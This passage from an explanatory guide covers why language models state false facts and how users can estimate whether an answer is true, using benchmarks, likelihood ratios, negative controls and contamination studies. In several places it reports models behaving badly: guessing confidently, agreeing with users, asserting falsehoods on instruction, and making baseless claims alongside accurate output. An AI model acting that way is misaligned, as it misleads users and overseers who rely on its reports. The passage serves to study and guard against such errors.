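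The exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, subtracts a few corrections. With N training examples and at least E wrong answers to each question, it is:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For 100 million examples, a 20% share seen once and 364 wrong dates, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%, minus δ. With only a million examples it would be under 8%, so it is weak for small data sets. It is also uninformative for facts such as the capitals of countries, which appear so often that the share seen once is about zero.

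The usual trace of such a guess is scatter, as in the three different wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. Three chatbots that the same team asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation named three titles, three years and three universities, and only one of the universities was right. Asking again will expose many of these guesses, though not one that the model happens to favor every time. The user can also consider how many people would have had reason to write the fact down. Einstein's birthday is in thousands of documents, while a private person's may be in a single obituary. (Inside the model, a signal that a name is familiar can also misfire and set off a guess.)

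### Falsehoods in the data and unsuitable tasks

Models also repeat errors from their training text, including popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The second stage of training removes some of these. The rest are harder for a user to notice than a guessed birthday, because the model may give the same answer each time, other models may agree, and a web search may turn up pages that repeat the error. To catch one, the user has to check the claim against a primary source, such as the original measurement or the text of the law.

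Models also make errors because they are poorly suited to some tasks. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word in chunks, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word and correctly counted one. On such tasks, a model can be wrong even when the fact is not obscure. The user can count the letters instead, and use a conventional program for longer calculations.

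Kalai and colleagues note that authors tend to mention their publications in many places, so rarity in the training data may not be the only cause of invented references. They suggest that a poor fit between model and task may also explain some of them. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

A model could avoid many of these errors by answering "I don't know". But Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for that answer, while the tenth gave only partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it attempted nearly every question and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

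One proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%. In a test, four leading models abstained more as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

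When a model guesses in a chat, its answer is often more precise than the evidence is likely to support. It may say "30 September" where a careful person would say "some time in autumn". A user can apply the remedy by telling the model the consequences of a mistake. If the model then withdraws its answer, that is a useful warning. If it keeps the answer, the negative scores are a reason not to be very reassured.

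### Prompts that steer the answer

The user's prompt can also introduce an error. "Why did the treaty fail?" assumes that it failed, and "List five studies that show this" assumes that there are five. Most questions in ordinary text have an answer, so the most likely continuation usually accepts the assumption. The models that classified made-up species of microbes accepted a false assumption in this way. A model may also respond to an unusual question with the answer to a more familiar one. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which could mislead some models even though the weights are equal.

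These errors tend to be visible in the answer, which repeats the prompt's wording or contains exactly the number of items the user asked for. A user can check for them by first asking whether the thing exists or the event happened, in a new conversation where the earlier wording can't influence the result.

Agreement with the user works similarly, except that the pressure comes from the user's opinion. Developers have had mixed success reducing this tendency. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less prone to hallucination and flattery than Sonnet 4.6. But in September it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. The company that runs a chatbot can put such instructions in a part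 of the input that the user never sees.

To test whether a model is just agreeing with them, users can ask the question once without giving an opinion and once while suggesting the opposite opinion. If the answer changes to match the opinion, it is weak evidence about the subject. This test won't reveal hidden instructions, because they stay the same in every conversation on that service. To check for those, users would have to ask a model on another service.

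### Errors that build on earlier text

A model's own words become part of the text that it continues. If a model starts its answer to "Is 91 a prime number?" with "Yes", the text that fits best next is an explanation of why 91 is prime, and the model may produce one, although 91 is 7 × 13. Researchers call this snowballing. One sign of it is a verdict that comes before all the reasons, especially if later statements depend on the verdict. Asking the model to defend its answer in the same conversation is a poor check, because the error is still in the input. It is better to ask about one of the supporting claims, such as "91 is not divisible by 7", in a new conversation.

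Retrieval adds more problems. The search may find nothing useful or the wrong document, or it may find the right document and the model may report something that isn't in it. To catch such a misreading, the user has to open the document and look for the claim. When a search fails, the scoring still favors a guess over an admission that nothing turned up. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on the model's tests published with it, has separate sections for factual hallucinations, false premises and "input hallucinations". A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

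### Are false claims inevitable?

In 2024 Xu and colleagues argued that no language model can ever be free of hallucinations. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a standard technique in the theory of computation, and goes roughly as follows. We can put all possible language models in a numbered list, because each is a computer program. We then go through all possible questions and assign one model to each, so that each model is assigned infinitely many questions. For each question, we define the correct answer to be something other than what the assigned model outputs. Every model on the list is then wrong infinitely many times, however much data it was trained on.

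Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this theorem and prove a slightly stronger version, but deny that it explains any practical failure. Even an infinite set of questions can be very unlikely to come up. If people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on, then all the questions after the twentieth come up less than once in a million times, so a model could be wrong on all of them and hardly anyone would notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues prove that, with enough good training data, a suitable procedure can make the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as we like, if we know something about how long the inputs tend to be.

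The proof makes no assumptions about the structure of language or of the truth, so it doesn't assume that a model can work out answers it has not seen from ones it has. In the worst case, "enough" data therefore means data that cover nearly all the questions people will actually ask. This fits with the result on birthdays, because as the data cover more of the questions, fewer facts appear only once and the minimum error rate falls. But people keep asking about new events and obscure people, so real data will probably not reach that coverage.

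A simpler way to avoid hallucinations is to abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. By the formula above, a model that makes no errors must be badly calibrated in the sense of δ, as this program is, but a finished chatbot doesn't have to keep its calibration from pretraining. In a summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues conclude that abstaining makes hallucinations avoidable, although accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

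This seems right, but abstaining has a drawback, because users want answers to questions that aren't in any database. Other theoretical work, which Kalai and colleagues cite, shows that for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. So the impossibility theorem matters less in practice than how often models answer wrongly and how many right answers developers would give up to reduce wrong ones.

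### How often current models are wrong

Kalai and colleagues ran four models on SimpleQA, then added a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. They report the share of right answers and a score equal to that share minus the share of wrong answers. The other figures here are calculated from those two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
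|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for all four models.

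Gemini 3 Pro has the fewest wrong answers before the check, but it almost never declines to answer. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 97% of the time, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some benchmarks call this share the hallucination rate. For one of them, AA-Omniscience from the company Artificial Analysis, Live in the Future lists May 2026 rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it got at most 43% wrong. If it gave wrong answers to 86% of that remainder, it got 37% of all the questions wrong, or about 0.65 for every correct answer. The site's figure of about 1.5 confident false answers for every correct one must therefore be wrong.

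A model that knows more does not necessarily abstain more often. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one. Anthropic found that, on factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. In July 2026, Anthropic also reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

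Error rates on everyday questions are much lower. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from late 2025, on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations and used another AI model to grade the responses. According to AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*, 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. These figures are compatible because a response with seven or eight claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being false, has about a 6% chance of including a false one.

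Developers also choose the conditions of their own tests. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with the model's best score across effort settings. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran the evaluations. A published rate is therefore a rough starting point for estimating the odds that an answer is false, and only for questions similar to those in the test.

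### Can a user eliminate every source of error?

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are true. Of the 20 false ones, 10 are guesses at rare facts, 4 are falsehoods from the training data, 3 come from loaded questions and 3 from misread documents. The user asks each question again in a new conversation, removes any assumptions from it and opens the documents. Suppose these checks expose 8 of the guesses and all 6 errors from loaded questions and misread documents, but also lead the user to reject 8 true answers. That leaves 72 true answers and 6 false ones, so an answer that passes the checks is about 92% likely to be true, up from 80%.

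Repeating the same checks won't raise the probability much further. Even if the user eventually caught the last two guesses without rejecting any more true answers, the probability would rise only to about 95%, because the 4 inherited falsehoods pass every time. There may also be errors from a source nobody has thought to list, as with the bent radio waves at Saturn.

So a user who sees only the text can't eliminate every source of error for a single factual answer, but often doesn't need to. Illingworth didn't have to find out where the 27% came from, because the paper itself showed that the figure was wrong. When a user can check a claim directly, by reading the document or redoing the sum, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at it. Elimination is most useful when no such check is available, or when there are too many claims to check and the user has to decide which to look at first.

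## Why are fluency and coherence weak evidence that an answer is true?

A user who can't check every answer will probably check the ones that look wrong and accept the ones that are clear, detailed and consistent. This is a good policy only if false answers usually look worse than true ones. For an answer that looks convincing, the likelihood ratio is:

likelihood ratio = P(looks convincing, if true) / P(looks convincing, if false)

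The strength of the evidence from a convincing answer is the share of true answers that look convincing divided by the share of false answers that do. True answers usually look convincing, so the first share is close to 1 and the ratio depends mainly on the second. If one false answer in twenty looks convincing, the ratio is nearly 20. If almost all of them do, the ratio is about 1, and looking convincing is almost no evidence that an answer is true.

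Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both probabilities by asking high school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew the basics of the subjects but could rarely solve the problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Those who saw only the question and the answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 1.1. An answer they accepted therefore had about a 53% chance of being right, up from 50% before they judged it. An expert would do better, but people often ask a model about subjects they are not experts in.

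### Nominal and effective options

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, try to explain why convincing outputs feel like much stronger evidence than they are. Suppose a model gives a detailed explanation that fits everything we know about some event. We think of the countless other things it could have written, and it seems very unlikely that it would produce such a good fit by luck. If there are N possible outputs, we put the chance of such a lucky fit at about 1 in N.

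But the model doesn't choose among them at random. Its training steers it toward outputs that people find plausible, so it will produce something convincing a fair share of the time even if it has no information about the event. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the reciprocal of that share the effective number of options, k. If one baseless output in 50 is convincing, k is 50, however many outputs are possible in principle. With q for the probability that a true result looks convincing:

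perceived likelihood ratio = q × N

actual likelihood ratio = q × k

phantom evidence = log(N/k)

In the running example, N is a million, k is 50 and q is 0.9. The observer thinks the ratio is 900,000, but it is 45. The observer therefore overestimates it by a factor of 20,000, or 4.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

Selection makes this worse. If someone runs the model 20 times and shows us only the best output, the chance that at least one baseless output is convincing is 1 − (1 − 1/50)²⁰, or about 33%. The ratio falls to 0.9/0.33, or about 2.7. This keeps q at 0.9; if a true result also gets 20 tries, the ratio is about 3. After about 34 tries, the chance of at least one convincing baseless output reaches about 50%.

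Suppose a claim had a 10% chance of being true beforehand. The perceived ratio would make it practically certain. A ratio of 45 would raise the chance to 83%, and a ratio of 2.7 to only 23%.

Kamitani and Shirakawa add a third factor, leakage, which occurs when the material used to judge an output has already been used to make it. A chatbot user does something similar when they type in a list of symptoms and are then impressed that the diagnosis fits them all. If a tenth of the process leaks, and a leaked output is convincing 90% of the time even when it is baseless, the share of baseless outputs that are convincing rises from 2% to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 90%, or 10.8%. The ratio for a single try then falls from 45 to about 8.

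These figures are illustrative, and the size of the gap depends on an N that the observer imagines. A careful evaluator would never assume that the chance of being right by luck is 1/N. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept this, and they admit that they chose the way of counting effective options that best suits their thesis, out of several. But the actual ratio depends only on the two probabilities in the fraction, which people can measure without knowing N.

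### Why polishing adds no information

Suppose an instrument indicates whether a switch is on or off and is right 80% of the time. If someone writes up the reading in a polished report with a diagram, the report still can't be right more than 80% of the time unless its writer also looked at the switch. The reading carries about 0.28 bits of information about the switch, out of a possible 1, and editing the report can't increase that.

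This is an instance of a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If the truth affects the data, the data affect the output and the output affects the reader's judgment, with no other connection between them, then:

information in the data ≥ information in the output ≥ information in the judgment

Here "information" means information about the truth. A language model's data are its training text and its input. Asking the model to make its answer longer, more confident or more professional adds nothing to those data.

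Rewriting can still help the reader, because a muddled answer may hide information that a clear one brings out. A model that works through a problem step by step may also make better use of what it learned in training. Both reduce how much information is lost between training and the answer, but neither adds to what the model learned. A web search or a correction from someone who knows the subject brings in new data, while a second model that judges only how the answer looks does not.

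### Negative controls

We have to produce baseless outputs on purpose to find out how often they look convincing. Kamitani and Shirakawa trace this idea to Francis Bacon, who four centuries ago told investigators to compile a "table of absence" and check that a property is absent where it should be. The made-up microbes in the first section were this kind of control.

Their main example comes from their own field, the reconstruction of what people see from recordings of brain activity. Image generators can turn these recordings into photorealistic pictures even when the brain signal contributes almost nothing. If 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, realism has a likelihood ratio of 1.06. Suppose the same pictures are instead tested by using each one to pick out the image the person saw from 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time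 and spurious ones 1%, the likelihood ratio is 90.

The harder test can also mislead. In one reanalysis, when the scoring used the same image features as the reconstruction method, reconstructions beat a single wrong candidate about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An independent comparison of the pixels gave a result close to chance. Kamitani and Shirakawa disclose that they took part in this reanalysis, which criticizes another group's study.

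A negative control has to include the whole procedure. In the running example, 2% of baseless outputs would be convincing if the control generated them one at a time. If the researcher normally picks the best of 20, the control should do so too, and the chosen output would then be convincing 33% of the time. It can also be hard to remove the truth without changing anything else. An invented name, for instance, may look odd and make the model more cautious. Kamitani and Shirakawa suggest using several imperfect controls in such cases and checking whether their results agree.

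### Regularities that a model has already learned

Three of Franklin's strategies depend on results having a pattern that errors would be unlikely to produce. They work much less well when the source of the results has learned that pattern.

Millikan's oil-drop experiment is a good example of arguing from the results themselves. Suppose a faulty apparatus scattered the changes in charge evenly, and a change passes if it is within a tenth of a unit of a whole number of units. A single change would pass by luck 20% of the time, and ten in a row would pass about once in ten million times. Real changes would nearly always pass, so ten passes in a row would have a likelihood ratio of about ten million in favor of real changes over a faulty apparatus.

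Suppose a language model writes a table of ten such measurements. Its training text contains many accounts of Millikan's result, so it will probably produce whole numbers of units even if it makes the measurements up, and the ratio is close to 1. A model could just as easily calculate periods that obey Kepler's third law for moons that don't exist. The pattern is good evidence that the model has learned the law, but not that anyone made the observations.

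Fit with accepted theory is also weak evidence that a language model's answer is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the events in which physicists found the W boson matched the theory in more than the particle's mass. Each had no jets (narrow sprays of particles) and an electron with high momentum at right angles to the beam. Unlike background processes in a detector, a language model can draw on the theory's predictions. If someone asks it for the results of a W boson experiment that never took place, it may well give a mass of about 80 GeV/c².

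A claim that fits a well-supported theory is still more likely to be true than one that doesn't. But that reason to believe the claim comes from the theory, and we would have it even if we had never asked the language model. Expectations can mislead people too. When Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation, they stopped looking for errors once they got the value their theory predicted. Later experimenters agreed on a different value.

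To judge a statistical result, you need to know how many attempts there were, as physicists found when they looked for bumps in graphs. Kamitani and Shirakawa calculate how far the best result typically stands out when there is nothing to find: 2.3 standard deviations in 100 tries, 3.1 in 1,000 and 4.8 in a million. AI makes it easy to try a million analyses, and a reader who sees only the best one can't tell how many others there were.

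### Witnesses who tell the same story

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it very probable. A false witness could have told any of a great many "equally possible" stories, so several false witnesses would be very unlikely to choose the same one by chance.

Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects. Each witness saw the culprit with a probability of 20% and otherwise guesses a name. If one witness names John, the probability that he did it rises from 1% to 21%. If a second, independent witness also names him, it rises to 87%. That is a large effect for two people who probably saw nothing, but it depends on how they came to agree:

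| Two witnesses name John | Probability that he did it |
|---|---|
| Independent, with guesses spread evenly over the suspects | 87% |
| The second repeats what the first said | 21% |
| Independent, but half of all guesses fall on John because he is notorious | 2% |
| Neither saw anything, and guesses are spread evenly | 1% |

Philosophers have disputed the last row. Lewis thought that each witness must have at least a little credibility. In 1985 Laurence BonJour denied this and held that enough agreement between independent witnesses would establish their story anyway. Erik Olsson later proved Lewis right under the usual definition of independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the argument. If a single report leaves the probability of the story unchanged, its likelihood ratio is 1. The ratios of independent reports multiply,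 so the combined ratio of any number of such reports is also 1. Michael Huemer, who had published a similar argument earlier, now thinks that this definition of independence is the wrong one. Under his alternative definitions, reports that look worthless individually can support the story together, but they aren't guaranteed to.

The sentences in a language model's answer are like witnesses who repeat what another witness said. Each sentence continues the ones before it, so they tend to agree whether or not they are true. They can still be partly independent, since different details may come from different parts of the training text. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a formula for partly dependent evidence. If n pieces of evidence each have a correlation of ρ with the others, they are worth about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 pieces are worth about 9, and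 no number of them is worth more than 10. Asking about each detail in a separate conversation makes the answers less dependent, but false stories that are common in the training text will still bias them.

Adding detail can make a story more coherent but less likely to be true. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" don't fit together well. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" makes them fit, but all three statements together can't be more probable than the first two alone. In the encyclopedia's example, a new witness supplies the third statement, and that testimony can make the larger story more credible than the smaller one was before. When a model adds an explanation to its own story, there may be no new witness to support it.

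Proofs show that no measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent set of reports is more probable, even if the reports are independent and somewhat credible. But in computer simulations, more coherent sets were more probable in most cases, for nearly all the measures that philosophers take seriously. So coherence is a useful guide when the reports come from good enough sources. The coherence of a single model answer is weak evidence mostly because the whole answer comes from one source.

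### When appearances do count

Contradictions in an answer are still strong evidence that part of it is false, because contradictory statements can't both be true. For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues planted errors in AI-written explanations of moral judgments about pictures, and asked 800 people whether the reasoning contained an error. People noticed 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the missing steps. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the explanations that had none.

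A reported error is about 4.5 times as likely for an explanation with a contradiction as for a sound one. Finding no error is much less informative, because it is only about 1.4 times as likely for a sound explanation as for one with a missing step. Missing steps were also the most common fault when six models wrote explanations with no planted errors, and they occurred in more than half of those explanations.

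A model's stated confidence can also give some information about whether its answer is right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They graded the models by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about as well as a human tester, but five models did worse than random guessing.

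A model's confidence can be much too high and still help to rank its answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometry and estimate its chance of solving each. For the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). It solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. Solved problems were therefore about 2.7 times as likely as unsolved ones to have had a high rating, although nine successes are too few to estimate this likelihood ratio precisely.

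In other tests, a model's stated confidence was weak evidence that its answer was right. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models from six labs, 72% of the wrong answers came with a stated confidence of about 80 or more out of 100. Even if every right answer had come with such confidence, the likelihood ratio would have been only 1/0.72, or about 1.4. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge writers' ages from their text. For five of the models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when they were wrong.

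The usefulness of a model's stated confidence also depends on when the user asks for it. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the confidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave before solving mathematics problems was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. After it had solved them, a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one about 79% of the time. It is therefore better to ask for a confidence estimate after the answer, and to test such estimates on similar questions before relying on them.

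Finally, some outputs are hard to fake. If we ask for two factors of 8,633 and the model answers 89 and 97, we can multiply them to check. A pair of numbers that only looked right would almost certainly fail. The factors have to agree with a number that we supplied and the model couldn't change, whereas the invented oil-drop measurements had to agree only with each other and with a well-known law. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that their argument is weak wherever an independent check is easy, as with machine-checked proofs and predictions of new data. Detail is useful in such cases because it gives us more to check.

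### How length, detail and tone affect trust

Experiments suggest that readers often respond to features of an answer that have little to do with its truth. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 were right. Given a right answer and a wrong one, people rated the right one higher about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time.

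Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People were less confident in answers that began "I am not sure", and their judgments were more accurate when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability.

Palod and colleagues compared different kinds of explanation. The ratios here are calculated from their acceptance rates:

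| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 |

They conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides really help. The figures only partly support this, because the full reasoning led people to accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. Each percentage also comes from only about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. But even the best ratio in the table raises the probability that an accepted answer is right only from 50% to 59%.

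A confident tone seems to make readers less critical. Park and colleagues found that people reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording but only 40.5% of those with confident wording, while their trust in the system hardly changed. These averages appear to include explanations without errors, so confident wording may make people less likely to object in general, rather than worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

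In *Trust Me on This* (2026), many participants preferred the worse of two answers when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

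Not every study finds such effects. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither the length nor the readability of answers predicted how much people's confidence changed. But that experiment was not designed to test length. Personalizing the answers added only 21 words, while in the older study, GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation did not affect people's confidence in their decisions. They were more confident when the system displayed high certainty and, to a smaller extent, when its advice was correct.

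Repetition can also be persuasive. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), five people asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn and saw several generated answers. One participant took ten matching answers as a sign that the model was drawing on a reliable source. Another said that if the main answer was the same every time, "I wouldn't even check Google." The model was right that Jupiter is denser, but participants would have seen the same agreement if it had repeated a wrong answer.

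## Do correct answers to known questions support a model's new answers?

How an answer looks is weak evidence of its accuracy, so a user might judge the model by its record instead. Franklin's first two strategies, calibration on known phenomena and reproduction of known artifacts, both rely on such a record.

Hydrogen emits visible light mainly at four wavelengths of the Balmer series, about 656, 486, 434 and 410 nanometers. Suppose a new spectrometer shows lines at those wavelengths, and then shows a line at 500 nanometers from an unknown substance. A physicist has good reason to believe the new reading, because the spectrometer sorts light by wavelength whatever substance it came from, and because the new line falls between lines that the instrument placed correctly. If all four hydrogen lines had been 2 nanometers too high, the physicist could have subtracted 2 nanometers from later readings.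 A language model's errors have no constant size or direction, so a test on known questions can estimate how often it is wrong but can't correct its new answers.

A failed check is useful too. The physicist Giacomo Morpurgo used a modern version of Millikan's apparatus to look for particles with a third or two thirds of the electron's charge. At first it gave a continuous spread of charges, contrary to everything physicists had measured since Millikan. After Morpurgo moved the plates of a capacitor further apart, it gave only whole charges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that no one could trust the apparatus to search for fractional charges until it gave this result. Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of science, emphasizes instead that Morpurgo adjusted the apparatus until it agreed with a theory he was willing to accept. Similarly, a user who rewords a prompt until the model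 passes a test may end up with wording that suits only the test questions, so the user should try it on a fresh set.

### What a known-answer test assumes

Correct answers to known questions support a model's new answer only if the known questions resemble the new one in the ways that affect the model's accuracy. The model also must not have an advantage on the known questions that it lacks on the new one, such as training data that contained the answers.

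The sociologist Harry Collins raised a general doubt about the first assumption. Joseph Weber had reported gravitational waves that six other experiments failed to find. Weber's critics fed sound pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, while Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. Collins argued that a substitute signal gives no independent reason to trust a detector, because one has to assume that the detector responds to the real signal in the same way. The encyclopedia sides with the critics, who had also exchanged data and tried Weber's method on their own results. Test questions are substitute signals too, and Collins's worry is more serious for them because it is much harder to tell which questions a model will process in the same way than which light a lens will.

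A model's accurate answers may not support its other answers, even in the same conversation. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from a set of result files but also made three baseless claims with the same confidence, including one about what a program did. Someone who checked only the tables would have had no reason to suspect the claims.

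Memorization can undermine the second assumption. With plain facts, it is a problem only if the test facts are more common in the training text than the fact the user needs. But if a problem requires reasoning, a memorized solution is not evidence that the model can solve the next one.

Published test questions often get into training text, a problem researchers call contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting exact copies is not enough, because paraphrases, partial solutions and discussions remain. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam in 57 subjects, and classed 13.8% of them as contaminated, including 66.7% of the philosophy questions.

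Suppose a model scores 90% on such a test and gets every contaminated question right. If 13.8% of the questions are contaminated, it answered (90 − 13.8)/(100 − 13.8), or 88%, of the others correctly. If 66.7% are contaminated, it answered only 70% of the others correctly.

Fresh or reworded questions give a more direct measure. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites a comparison in which some models did up to 8% better on GSM8K, a public set of school math problems, than on a new set written to match it. In the MMLU study, six models scored 7 points lower on average when the questions referred to their subject indirectly, and 19.8 points lower in law and in ethics. Some of that drop may be because the indirect wording was harder to understand. Still, a user who takes test questions from a published quiz will probably overestimate the model.

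### Writing a test

A user can put together a reasonable test in an hour or two:

1. Decide what kind of question the test is for, such as "In what year did this little-known chemist publish this paper?"
2. Collect at least 20 questions of that kind, as difficult and as obscure as the real ones, with answers from a trusted source such as a library catalog.
3. Mix in a similar number of questions about invented people, papers or events, worded in the same way.
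4. Ask each question in a new conversation, with the model, settings and search tools that the real question will get.
5. Count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

A user's own life and work are a good source of obscure questions. The researcher Monperrus asked dozens of models about Monperrus's own biography and could easily recognize any invented job or discovery. Several models made no false claims, and others made more than one.

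When the model disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, found 16 official answers to be incorrect or physically impossible. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed model answers that six physics tests had marked wrong, and traced 63% of these apparent errors to faults in the tests. The user should therefore look up the correct answer again for each apparent error, and ideally for a few of the apparent successes.

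### Questions about things that do not exist

The invented items are negative controls. Any substantive answer to them is a confabulation, so they are easy to score. For *PhantomBench* (2026), Jung and Gonen made 62,411 of them by recombining parts of real names, which gave "levamisole dermatitis" and the "Dock Hill miners' strike", and discarding any that appeared in a very large collection of text. They tested 21 models, mostly small ones and all older than today's best. The table gives the share of questions about invented terms to which some of the models gave a substantive answer:

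| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 21% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |

When asked whether invented terms existed, Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely said they did, but when asked what they meant, it explained about one in three. A control made up only of questions about existence would therefore greatly underestimate how often the model invents meanings for terms.

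Specialist training did not reliably help. The legal model SaulLM answered 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it came from. One medical model did worse than its general counterpart and another did much better.

A model's honesty doesn't necessarily improve as much as its knowledge. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 70.2% of a set of short factual questions correctly, up from about 46% for the best earlier Claude model. Honesty on questions with false premises rose only from 76% to 80%.

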